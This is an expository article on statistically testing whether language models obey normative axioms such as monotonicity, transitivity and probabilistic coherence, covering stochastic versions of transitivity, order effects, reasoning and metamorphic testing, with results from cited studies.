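# Statistically testing whether an AI model obeys a normative axiom

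## Axioms as claims about every input

A normative axiom is a rule about how a decision-maker should behave in every case of a given kind. Economists use such rules to define rational choice, and voting theorists use them to compare election methods. Researchers now apply them to generative AI models, which answer requests in ordinary language. Nobody can try a model on every possible request, so a tester checks the rule on a sample of them and infers from the results how the model behaves on the rest.

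A resume-screening system should prefer a candidate who has every relevant qualification that a rival has and at least one more. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine large language models (LLMs) against this rule in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They collected 186 job descriptions, used two LLMs to write resumes that met the requirements, and then removed or added one to three qualifications, so they knew which resume in each pair was better. When the resumes differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose the better one in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which LLM had written them, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44% to 50%. When they differed by three, the figures rose to 98% or 99% for GPT-5 and to between 76% and 88% for Llama.

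The rule covers many more cases than any such test. A job with ten relevant qualifications allows 1,024 combinations of them, and these form 58,025 pairs in which one candidate has every qualification the other has and at least one more. Candidates can describe each combination in any wording, at any length and in any language, and either resume can come first in the prompt (the text that the model receives). The model accepts all these variations, so the number of cases has no practical limit.

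### Four rules in words and symbols

Written in full, an axiom has the form "for all inputs in a stated domain, if the inputs meet some condition, then the model's answers must meet another". *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presents a language for writing rules of this form, where k is the number of model runs that a check has to compare. Checking a bank's rule that applicants with no income get no loan takes one run. Checking the rule that a rejected applicant must still be rejected if their income falls takes two, because neither answer is wrong by itself. A violation is an input, or a set of related inputs, on which the model's answers break the axiom.

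The table lists four axioms, where s is a score, ≻ means "ranks strictly above", and ⪰ᵢ and ≻ᵢ are person i's weak and strict preferences. The expression f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) is the model's answer to request X when n people have stated the preferences P₁ to Pₙ.

| Axiom | What must hold in every case | Answers in one check |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If x′ is at least as good as x in the relevant respects, then s(x′) ≥ s(x) | Two |
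| Transitivity | If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ c | Three |
| Coherence, for an event and its negation | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | Two |
| Pareto condition | If Y₁ ⪰ᵢ Y₂ for every person i and Y₁ ≻ᵢ Y₂ for at least one, then f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ≠ Y₂ | One, set against alternatives that the model did not produce |

Monotonicity ties a change in the input to a direction of change in the answer. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used a version for resumes: removing relevant evidence should not improve an evaluation, and adding it should not worsen one. This version permits ties, so a screener that shortlists everybody obeys it. The LLM MiniMax-M3 came close to that in one of their cases. Its average score for a software engineer's resume fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when they removed three required qualifications, but when they asked for a yes or no, it shortlisted every version every time.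 Castleman and colleagues used a strict rule, under which abstaining also counts as an error. Abstentions made up a median of 93% of errors across their nine models. For eight of the nine, a rule that allowed ties would have turned at least 84% of the errors into passes. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker resume in 65% of its errors, and those would still count as violations.

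Testing transitivity requires answers to three separate prompts. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, illustrate it with an LLM that compares possible military targets. If it judges an attack on A morally worse than one on B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no assignment of numbers to the targets can reproduce all three judgments, though one could reproduce any two. Some triples cannot reveal a cycle. If B beats both A and C, no result between A and C can create one. The check in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, treats such triples as untestable. It gave violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 as judges of those answers. Counting untestable triples as passes would give lower rates for the same judgments.

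Coherence links the probabilities a model gives to related events. If it gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6, it should give no rain 0.4, even when the second question comes in a separate conversation. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, under which stated probabilities are coherent exactly when a single probability measure fits all of them. So a coherent model also never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, and each further event a tester asks about adds another answer that the same measure has to fit.

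A tester cannot check the Pareto condition from the model's own answers alone. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a function that takes a request and people's stated preferences and returns one outcome. In the paper's example, a chatbot recommends degree courses to school students, and education authorities, parents' associations and universities each state what they want from its replies. A reply breaks the condition if some other possible reply would suit all of them at least as well and at least one of them better. The model never wrote that other reply, so the tester has to find it, and checking every pair of outcomes is infeasible for most AI systems.

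### A model as a distribution over answers

A generative model does not attach one fixed answer to each prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random, and repeats. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the probabilities as

P(i | x, τ) = exp(uᵢ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ(x)/τ)

where x is the prompt, uᵢ(x) is the model's internal score for token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ is a setting: a high value spreads the probabilities out, and a value near zero concentrates them on the token with the top score. For a tester, then, the model is a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over answers. Repeated calls can differ even at temperature zero, and Roy and colleagues ran each resume 20 times at that setting to allow for it.

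An axiom has to specify which feature of this distribution it governs. Buchanan and Foster asked LLMs to choose between investment portfolios and counted monotonicity as satisfied when the portfolio with the higher expected return and lower risk had the higher probability. A model that picks the inferior portfolio in 40% of runs passes their test but would fail a rule that applied to every run. Stochastic transitivity similarly applies transitivity to choice probabilities. Buchanan and Foster point out that the scores within one prompt are numbers, so their order is automatically transitive and a cycle can arise only across prompts.

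Prompts also contain features that ought not to matter. When Roy and colleagues showed pairs of resumes to Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both models picked the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. A model can pass on a pair in one order and fail in the other, so the stated domain has to specify whether the test includes both orders. The role a prompt assigns to the model raises a similar issue. Andrews suggests fixing one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether probabilities from different roles should agree.

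### One counterexample against many passes

An axiom is a claim about every input, so a single genuine violation refutes it. Passing tests can't prove it unless they cover the whole domain, which they can never do for free text. *OptimismBench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting bias, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the rule that "A and B" cannot be likelier than A. The model's violation rate was 0% in English and eight other languages, but 5% in Japanese. A test limited to the first nine languages would have missed these violations.

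A refutation depends on the test case being valid. Roy and colleagues asked experts to compare resumes before and after the edits, and 79.6% of 186 judgments matched the intended order. Where the experts would agree with the model instead, the test may be wrong. When a model's answers vary randomly, one violation still refutes a rule about every answer, but refuting a rule about probabilities takes repeated runs.

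Andrews notes that classical axioms of rational choice cover every conceivable comparison, and that some of them, such as continuity conditions, have no content for a finite set of options. Andrews therefore uses theorems about finite data. If a model's answers pass a test based on these theorems, no further test of the same answers can reject them under the same standard of rationality, but the result doesn't cover questions the model wasn't asked. A proof for every input has to come from how the model is built. For example, Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained models under constraints which guarantee that extra job experience can only count in a candidate's favour, whereas an ordinary LLM has no such guarantee.

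### Existence, frequency and distance

Testers can ask whether a violation exists, how often violations occur, and how much of the model's behaviour would have to change for the rule to hold. The answers can differ widely. Suppose a model scores 1,000 resumes, each better than the one before, and the rule is that a better resume gets a higher score. If the model's only mistake is to score the weakest resume above all the others, 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs are violations, about 0.2%, and changing one score makes the rule hold. If the model instead swaps the scores of neighbours, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, only 500 pairs are violations, about 0.1%, but 500 scores, half of the total, would have to change. The smallest share of answers that would have to change is the distance from the axiom, which computer scientists study in property testing.

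How often violations appear depends on how the tester picks the cases. A tester who compares only neighbouring resumes finds violations in half of the cases when the neighbours' scores are swapped, and in 0.1% of them when one resume is out of place. The input distribution is the rule for drawing test inputs, and the violation rate is the probability that a test case drawn from it shows a violation. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) scored LLMs by the share of decisions in its own questionnaires that satisfied four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored higher. These scores are useful for comparing models, but the percentages apply only to those questionnaires. A rate for one axiom also doesn't apply to another. In *OptimismBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the rule about "A and B"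 in English, but it had a violation rate of 29.2% on a dose-response rule, which requires a stated probability to keep moving in one direction as a cause grows stronger.

A test on a sample can raise a false alarm, reporting a violation when the model obeys the rule, or miss a violation that exists. A false alarm can happen when chance variation in the model's answers looks like a reversal. Power is the probability that a test detects a violation of a given size or frequency. If 1% of cases are violations, a test of 100 independent cases has a 63% chance of including at least one; at a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. To show how high the violation rate could still be, testers compute an upper confidence bound, using a method that places the bound above the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated tests. The bound stays above zero even when a test finds no violations.

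### Why people demand axioms, and why they dispute them

Some axioms protect whoever relies on a model from exploitation. Suppose a model prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and starts with a. A trader can sell it c for a plus a small fee, then b for c plus a fee, then a for b plus a fee. The model ends up with a again, but with less money. Economists call this scheme a money pump. Incoherent probabilities allow a similar scheme, called a Dutch book. A model that gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 would accept 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does not. Buying both tickets costs $1.20 and returns only $1, whether or not it rains.

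Monotonicity is usually justified as a matter of fair treatment. Wang and Gupta show that a model that best fits its data can still penalise candidates for having more job experience, especially where data are sparse. They treat the ban on such penalties as a duty rather than a matter of statistical outcomes. In credit scoring, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), monotonicity prevents a score from penalising a borrower who reduces exposure, but a monotone score can still have unequal effects across groups. The Pareto condition guards against a system that ignores unanimous preferences, but it doesn't guarantee fairness either. Bachmann and colleagues observe that an outcome that is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else may satisfy it.

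Violating an axiom is not always a fault, because some axioms are disputable as norms. Buchanan and Foster concede that rationality alone does not require their portfolio rule, since an investor who likes risk may prefer the riskier option. Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, raises a similar objection to coherence. Someone may prefer betting on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to betting on an urn with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. That person acts as though red and black in the unknown urn each had a probability below one half, so the two probabilities sum to less than 1. Tak and colleagues found a strong preference for known odds in the LLM Qwen3, and Andrews allows that some people might want this caution in a system that faces genuine uncertainty. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether an LLM should hold a single moral ranking.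 A system in a high-stakes setting with a fixed protocol may need one, while a system with many users may do better to accommodate several.

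## Violations when the answers are random

Transitivity is a rule about preferences, but a generative model's answers vary from run to run. If a model picks a over b in 70% of runs and b over a in 30%, the rule does not determine whether that counts as a ≻ b. The revealed-preference tests that Andrews recommends do not resolve this either, because they treat every choice as fixed. The tester has to restate the axiom as a claim about probabilities. The axiom can be restated in several ways, and a model can pass one version and fail another on the same answers.

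### From "never" to "rarely"

Softmax, the formula given earlier for token probabilities, gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability at any temperature above zero, because exponentials are always positive. Suppose that at temperature 1 the token for the better of two options scores 5 points higher than the token for the worse one. The model then picks the worse option with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 7 times in 1,000 calls. With a gap of 10 points, it still picks the worse option about 5 times in 100,000.

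Buchanan and Foster ran into this problem with completeness, the axiom that a chooser can rank any two options. They counted it as satisfied when the model answers with one of the offered labels. They note that at a positive temperature no model is certain to do this unless software blocks all other tokens, so they measured how close the probability came to one. The rule "the model never picks the worse option" fails for the same reason in every model that samples this way, so there is no need to test it. A test can, however, support or refute the claim that the model picks the worse option in fewer than 1% of runs.

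Cycles can also arise by chance. Suppose a model ranks a over b over c and follows that ranking in 90% of its answers, independently each time. A tester who asks about each pair once will see a cycle with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If the model answers at random, the probability is 25%. A cycle in a single pass is therefore weak evidence that the model's preferences are cyclic.

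### Four versions of transitivity

Let P_xy be the probability that the model chooses x over y, so that P_yx = 1 − P_xy. Each version of stochastic transitivity restricts these probabilities differently.

**Weak stochastic transitivity** requires that the options can be ranked so that P_xy ≥ 0.5 whenever x ranks above y. A majority of any size counts as a preference.

**The 0.9-threshold version** requires a ranking of the options such that P_xy ≥ 0.9 whenever x ranks above y. Wasson and colleagues call this the high certainty model.

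**Strong stochastic transitivity** requires that if P_xy ≥ 0.5 and P_yz ≥ 0.5, then P_xz ≥ max(P_xy, P_yz). This follows if each option has a place on a single scale and options further apart are easier to tell apart. Since x and z are at least as far apart as either neighbouring pair, the model should choose between them at least as reliably.

**Mixture of rankings, or random utility.** The model behaves as though it drew a complete ranking at random for each question and answered from it. If θ(R) is the probability of drawing ranking R, then

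P_xy = Σ θ(R), summed over all rankings R that place x above y.

The mixture version implies an inequality that is easy to check. If x is above y in 80% of the rankings and y is above z in 70%, then at least 50% of the rankings have both features, and all of those place x above z. In general, P_xz must be at least P_xy + P_yz − 1, which testers usually write as

P_xy + P_yz − P_xz ≤ 1.

For up to five options, a set of probabilities fits some mixture exactly when every ordered triple satisfies this inequality. With six or more options, the probabilities must also meet other conditions.

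A model can pass the weak test and fail the mixture test, or the reverse, as two examples from Wasson and colleagues show. In the first, the model always chooses x over y and y over z, but splits evenly between x and z. It passes the weak test with the ranking x, y, z, because it chooses the higher-ranked option in each pair with probability at least 0.5. It fails the mixture test because 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is above the limit of 1. If x always beats y and y always beats z, every ranking in the mixture must be x, y, z, so x should always beat z.

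In the second example, P_xy and P_yz are both 0.6 and P_xz is 0.4. The majorities form a cycle, so the weak test fails. The mixture test passes, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. One mixture that produces these numbers uses the ranking xyz 40% of the time and the rankings yzx, zxy and zyx 20% of the time each. Each ranking is transitive, but combining them in these proportions produces a majority cycle.

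The two forms of the weak test can disagree when there is an exact tie. Many researchers state the weak version as a rule for every ordered triple: if P_xy ≥ 0.5 and P_yz ≥ 0.5, then P_xz ≥ 0.5. The first example fails this form because z ties with x and x beats y, yet z never beats y. If P_xz is changed from 0.5 to 0.51, the example passes both forms of the weak test and still fails the mixture test.

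People's choices also show why the strong version is demanding. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalysed a snack experiment where participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. The strong version requires the last figure to be at least 84%. But a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking can produce all three figures, for example if 39% of people rank fruit snacks first and most of the others rank them last.

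| P_xy, P_yz, P_xz | Weak | 0.9 threshold | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 0.84, 0.58, 0.61 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 1, 1, 0.9 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last row matters in practice because a model that answers every question at random passes three of the four tests. A pass therefore does not show that the model has preferences.

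### Reading probabilities or counting answers

Testers can obtain the choice probabilities in two ways. If a prompt asks for a single token, such as "1" or "2", and the developer makes token probabilities available, they can read the probabilities directly, with no sampling error. Wasson and colleagues did this for five models. They rescaled the probabilities of the two labels to sum to 1, which changed little because the labels together already had an average probability of at least 98% in every model. They had to leave out the Claude models because Anthropic does not make these probabilities available.

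The alternative is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, as Buchanan and Foster did for proprietary models. This works with any model but can take many calls. Suppose a tester wants to tell a choice probability of 0.55 from an even split, using a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power. The number of independent answers needed is about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 620,

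where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. A probability of 0.6 would take about 155 answers, and 0.51 about 15,500. Wasson and colleagues needed 1,260 readings for their whole study. Sampling each of those probabilities 620 times would have taken about 780,000 calls.

The weak test therefore takes many samples when the probability is near 0.5. Reading the probability directly avoids the sampling, but a reading of 0.501 counts as a preference just as 0.95 does, although a small change in the prompt might reverse a preference that weak. The 0.9-threshold version is less fragile because a model that passes it is far from indifferent on every pair.

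### Moral choices in five models

Wasson and colleagues asked whether models' moral judgments fit a ranking of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each question described two wrongs, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats and an American ambassador mocking Americans abroad, and asked which was worse. The researchers wrote questions for all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities.

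Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak test, 8 passed the 0.9-threshold test and 13 passed the mixture test. No model passed any of the tests on all 12 of its sets.

| Model (12 sets each) | Weak | 0.9 threshold | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The weak result of 36 passes in 60 points to a good deal of structure, because a model that chose each winner at random would almost never pass. Of the 2,097,152 patterns of winners across 21 pairs, only 5,040, or 0.24%, are transitive. A set fails if even one of its 35 triples contains a cycle. GPT-5.2 failed twice, both times only on the triple of authority, emotional care and loyalty at the second level of severity. DeepSeek failed on the same triple, and both models did so in both presentation orders,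 so this cycle does not depend on which wrong came first.

The mixture test is also strict because it requires a model that is certain about neighbouring principles to be almost as certain about distant ones, as the row 1, 1, 0.9 in the earlier table illustrates. Some of GPT-5.2's sets and one of Llama 4's passed the 0.9-threshold test but failed the mixture test. The researchers conclude that when the models' choices are transitive, a single ranking usually describes them better than a mixture does.

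### Presentation order and averaging

Reversing the order of the two wrongs should not change which is worse. Across the 30 combinations of model and severity, it changed the result of the weak test in 8 and of the mixture test in 5. In 26 of the 30, it changed either the ranking or the triples that formed cycles. At one level of severity, Grok ranked harm to physical wellbeing as the worst of the seven wrongs in the original order and as the second least bad in the reverse order. One of Llama 4's rankings almost completely reversed.

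A preference for one position can produce perfect transitivity. Suppose a tester orders the wrongs in every pair by the same sequence, such as authority before fairness and fairness before loyalty, and the model always picks whichever wrong comes first. Its answers will match the tester's sequence and pass all four tests. Reversing every pair will give the opposite ranking, which also passes. The tester can find out that the answers don't depend on the content only by comparing the two orders.

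Buchanan and Foster measured position effects separately by offering models the same portfolio under both labels, so each label should have a probability of one half. Their index is 1 − |P_A − P_B| / (P_A + P_B), so a 70–30 split scores 0.6. Models did poorly on this test and on independence of irrelevant alternatives, but their choices between different portfolios were almost perfectly transitive. Both studies relied on a single token without prior reasoning, so that method alone cannot explain the cycles in the moral study. The cycles probably arose because the options were so close. Buchanan and Foster found that changes in presentation altered choices only when a model was nearly indifferent, and Wasson and colleagues had deliberately grouped wrongs of similar severity.

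Many researchers deal with order effects by averaging. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture tests. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. Gemini's average passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 sets did. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The researchers say the same of GPT-5.2, but their list shows that its averaged ranking matched the individual rankings in both orders at the fourth level of severity.

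The researchers call this an aggregation artifact, and simple arithmetic can reproduce it. Suppose P_xy, P_yz and P_xz are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in one set and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 in another. Each set contains a strong cycle, in opposite directions, but their average is 0.5 for every pair, which passes the weak, strong and mixture tests. Averaging can never turn passes into a failure on the mixture test, because a blend of mixtures is a mixture. It can on the weak test. For example, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, 0.9, 0 both fit a ranking, but their average, 0.55, 0.75, 0.45, forms a cycle. A tester who wants to know whether a model obeys the axiom in each presentation order has to run the test before averaging.

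### Separating cycles from noise

With sampled answers, the tester sees frequencies rather than probabilities, and has to judge whether a model that obeys the rule could have produced a pattern that breaks it. Testing every pair separately does not work well because false alarms accumulate. With 21 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 66%.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, judged the whole pattern of answers at once with a Bayes factor. Here, this is the probability of the observed answers under a version of transitivity divided by their probability under a hypothesis that allows any choice probabilities. They took a Bayes factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and values in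 between as inconclusive.

The researchers gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 choices between simple gambles taken from experiments on people. One set ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Someone who compares neighbouring gambles by the prize, but distant ones by the chance of winning, would produce a cycle. They used five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing the numbers and ten random seeds, making 60,000 choices in total. Of 600 Bayes factors, 11 counted against transitivity, 10 for the mixture version and 1 for the weak version. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for 7 of the 11. Six arose when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. The base models, which were not further trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, had no failures.

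These results are less reassuring than the small number of failures suggests. Song and colleagues pooled 20 answers per pair, 10 in each order. With so few answers, an ordinary one-sided test would distinguish a choice probability of 0.55 from 0.5 only about 6% of the time. Pooling also hides position effects. A model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble in exactly 10 of 20 answers, which looks like indifference. An even split satisfies every inequality of the mixture version, so the Bayes factor would strongly favour that version, while the evidence on the weak version would be inconclusive. The base models' lack of failures could therefore reflect indifference or a habit of choosing by position as easily as stable preferences.

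Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested more directly whether intransitivity is only noise. They used seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. Their null hypothesis was that every item has one fixed score and that the probability of choosing i over j depends only on the gap between their scores. They call this narrower family "random utility", and all its members obey strong stochastic transitivity.

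The test has four steps:

1. Estimate each item's score by its average win rate against the other 49 items.
2. Fit a curve that turns the gap between two scores into a choice probability. The curve may have any shape, provided that it never falls as the gap grows and equals 0.5 at a gap of zero.
3. Arrange each triple by score, so that i is highest and k lowest, and compute the shortfall from strong transitivity, max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0). Average it over all triples.
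4. Use the fitted curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, a procedure known as a bootstrap, and count how often the simulated shortfall is at least as large as the real one.

If simulated answers rarely show a shortfall this large, sampling noise around one scale is a poor explanation. Chawla and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis for almost every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. To rule out effects of wording and order, the researchers repeated the test separately for each fixed prompt and presentation order, and every result remained significant at the 5% level.

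With enough answers, a bootstrap test can detect a statistically significant violation that is too small to matter to a user. On city populations, Qwen 3.6 35B's average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 0.0002, whereas OLMo 3 7B's excess on the car dilemmas was 0.09.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the models hold several rankings at once. A mixture of up to five rankings, with some random answering, usually predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. The mixture version did badly in the moral study, but the standard there was different. Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to reproduce 21 exact probabilities, while Chawla and colleagues tested only whether a mixture predicts better than one ranking. Having several rankings also does not always mean having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest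 city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks more like confusion than a difference in values.

Si suggests that the strong version can instead fail because some pairs are harder to compare than others. Choice probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 fit a single ranking if the third pair is hard to judge, but they fit no mixture, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1. So rejecting one scale with uniform noise does not show that a model has several rankings. Si also warns that the ordinary bootstrap can give wrong answers when the test statistic is the distance from the data to the set of all mixtures. The statistic's distribution changes abruptly at that set's edges and corners, so Si uses a modified method that keeps the false-alarm rate correct there.

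### Choices made without reasoning

The main objection to much of this evidence is that a single forced token may not be the model's considered choice. Song and colleagues restricted answers to one token because some base models rambled, in one case choosing each gamble in turn and then neither. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that treating the first token's probability as a preference is an assumption, and that models sometimes reach a different conclusion when they can elaborate before answering. They switched reasoning off in all five models and leave open whether reasoning would make choices more transitive.

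Reasoning also makes the probabilities harder to measure. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach its final answer through many different chains of thought, and the probability of that answer is an average over all of them. Measuring the probability after one chain gives the value for that chain alone. To estimate the average, a tester has to sample complete answers, so each of the 620 runs for a close pair produces a long and expensive output.

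Evidence from 2026 suggests that reasoning helps, though not always. Reasoning models scored higher in Tak and colleagues' questionnaires. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) compared the same models with reasoning off and on in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which each higher rung has more of whatever made the original statement worth choosing. They had the models choose between every rung and 30 outside statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a higher rung to a lower one and the lower one to an outside statement, but prefers the outside statement to the higher rung, its preferences form a cycle. A ladder passed against an outside statement if the model never chose a higher rung less often than a lower one.

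| Model | Passes, reasoning off | Passes, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

With reasoning on, the pass rate rose in five of the six models, and most in the smallest GPT-5.4. Some of the gain may not reflect greater coherence, because the rule permits ties, so a model that rejects all seven rungs every time also passes. Ajayi and colleagues separately tested for a reliable upward trend, and the share of comparisons with one fell in all six models. This would be expected if reasoning made more of the models' choices all-or-nothing.

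Even with reasoning on, the best model failed in about a fifth of the comparisons. Chawla and colleagues also tested models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B Think, and recorded only their final choices. A single scale with uniform noise did not explain those choices either, and OLMo's excess shortfall on the car dilemmas was the largest in the study.

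## Checking answers against each other with metamorphic relations

The transitivity tests checked only whether a model's choices were consistent with each other, so the testers didn't need to know the correct answer to questions such as whether trapping stray cats is worse than mocking one's own country. Software engineers use the same approach for programs whose output they cannot verify. In software testing, an oracle is a procedure that decides whether an answer, or a set of answers, is acceptable, and the oracle problem is the lack of a practical one.

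Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking a program's answers against each other when it is hard to confirm that a single answer is correct. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route of length 34 is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from c to a must equal that from a to c. The program, which updated distances incorrectly, returned 34 for the first trip, and running it on the reverse trip exposed the error.

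Reversing the trip does not catch every mistake. A program that added 5 to every distance would pass. It would fail another of their checks, which splits the route at a point along the way and requires the distances of the two parts to add up to the distance of the whole route. The sum of the parts would include the extra 5 twice, while the distance of the whole route would include it only once.

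Language models make the oracle problem worse. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that many requests to an LLM have several acceptable answers, so a tester cannot simply compare the output with a stored solution.

### How one test works

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how answers must be related when their inputs are related in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

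Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

where f is the model, n is at least two, Rᵢ is the input relation and Rₒ is the output relation. The tester starts with a source input and changes it to make a follow-up input that satisfies Rᵢ. If the answers do not satisfy Rₒ, the test reports a violation.

One of their tests of GPT-4 went as follows:

1. **Choose a source input.** The researchers took two statements, a premise and a hypothesis, from an existing dataset. GPT-4 had to label the hypothesis as following from the premise ("entailment"), contradicting it, or neither ("neutral").
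2. **Make the follow-up input.** They paraphrased the text and left the instructions to the model unchanged.
3. **Run the model on both.** GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the source input and "entailment" to the paraphrase.
4. **Check the output relation.** A paraphrase should not change the label, so the pair of answers is a violation.

The tester can report this violation without knowing which label is right. Here "neutral" was right, because the hypothesis was that a man was performing and the premise left open whether he was just playing at home.

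Much smaller edits can also change an answer. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a paper introducing software for these tests, describes a case in which GPT-4o was asked which geological features glaciers form. The accompanying text mentioned only that glaciers form in an area called a cirque, and GPT-4o was instructed to write "unknown" if the text did not contain the answer. It correctly wrote "unknown", but when the researchers added random spaces to the input, it wrote "cirque".

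### Equality, direction and difference

Most relations in the literature that Cho and colleagues reviewed require answers to be equal, as the paraphrase test does. Others require answers to differ. For instance, adding "not" to a hypothesis should change its label. A third group specifies the direction of the change, so adding an emphatic adverb to a film review should make its sentiment score more extreme.

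A model that gives every input the same answer passes every equality relation but fails every relation that requires a difference. A model that picks one of three labels at random passes a difference relation two-thirds of the time and an equality relation only one-third of the time. Using both kinds of relation therefore guards against passing a model that ignores its inputs.

Several axioms fit this form directly:

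| Axiom | Input relation | Output relation |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | The second resume adds a relevant qualification to the first | The score does not fall |
| Coherence | The second question asks about the negation of the first event | The two probabilities sum to 1 |
| Transitivity | Three prompts cover the three pairs that a, b and c form | The three choices do not form a cycle |
| Independence of presentation order | The second prompt lists the same two options in reverse | The model chooses the same option |

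Transitivity had to be reworded because the condition in the formula above concerns only the inputs, while the usual statement, "if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ c", has a condition on the model's answers. "The three choices do not form a cycle" states the same requirement entirely in terms of the output relation. The Pareto condition does not fit the formula, because it compares one answer with alternatives that the model never gave.

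A metamorphic relation is not necessarily a sound norm. For example, Cho and colleagues tested a relation that requires a review's sentiment to become stronger when its nouns and adjectives are put in capitals. The models violated it in 21% of tests, but a developer might reasonably want "GREAT" and "great" to receive the same score. By contrast, the reversed trip in the route example must have the same length, as a matter of mathematics.

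### Results from 561,000 tests

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 distinct relations. They implemented 36 of these for four tasks: answering questions about a text, labelling inferences, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. They ran about 561,000 tests on three models, using 1,000 randomly chosen inputs per task. Each test compared two or more answers.

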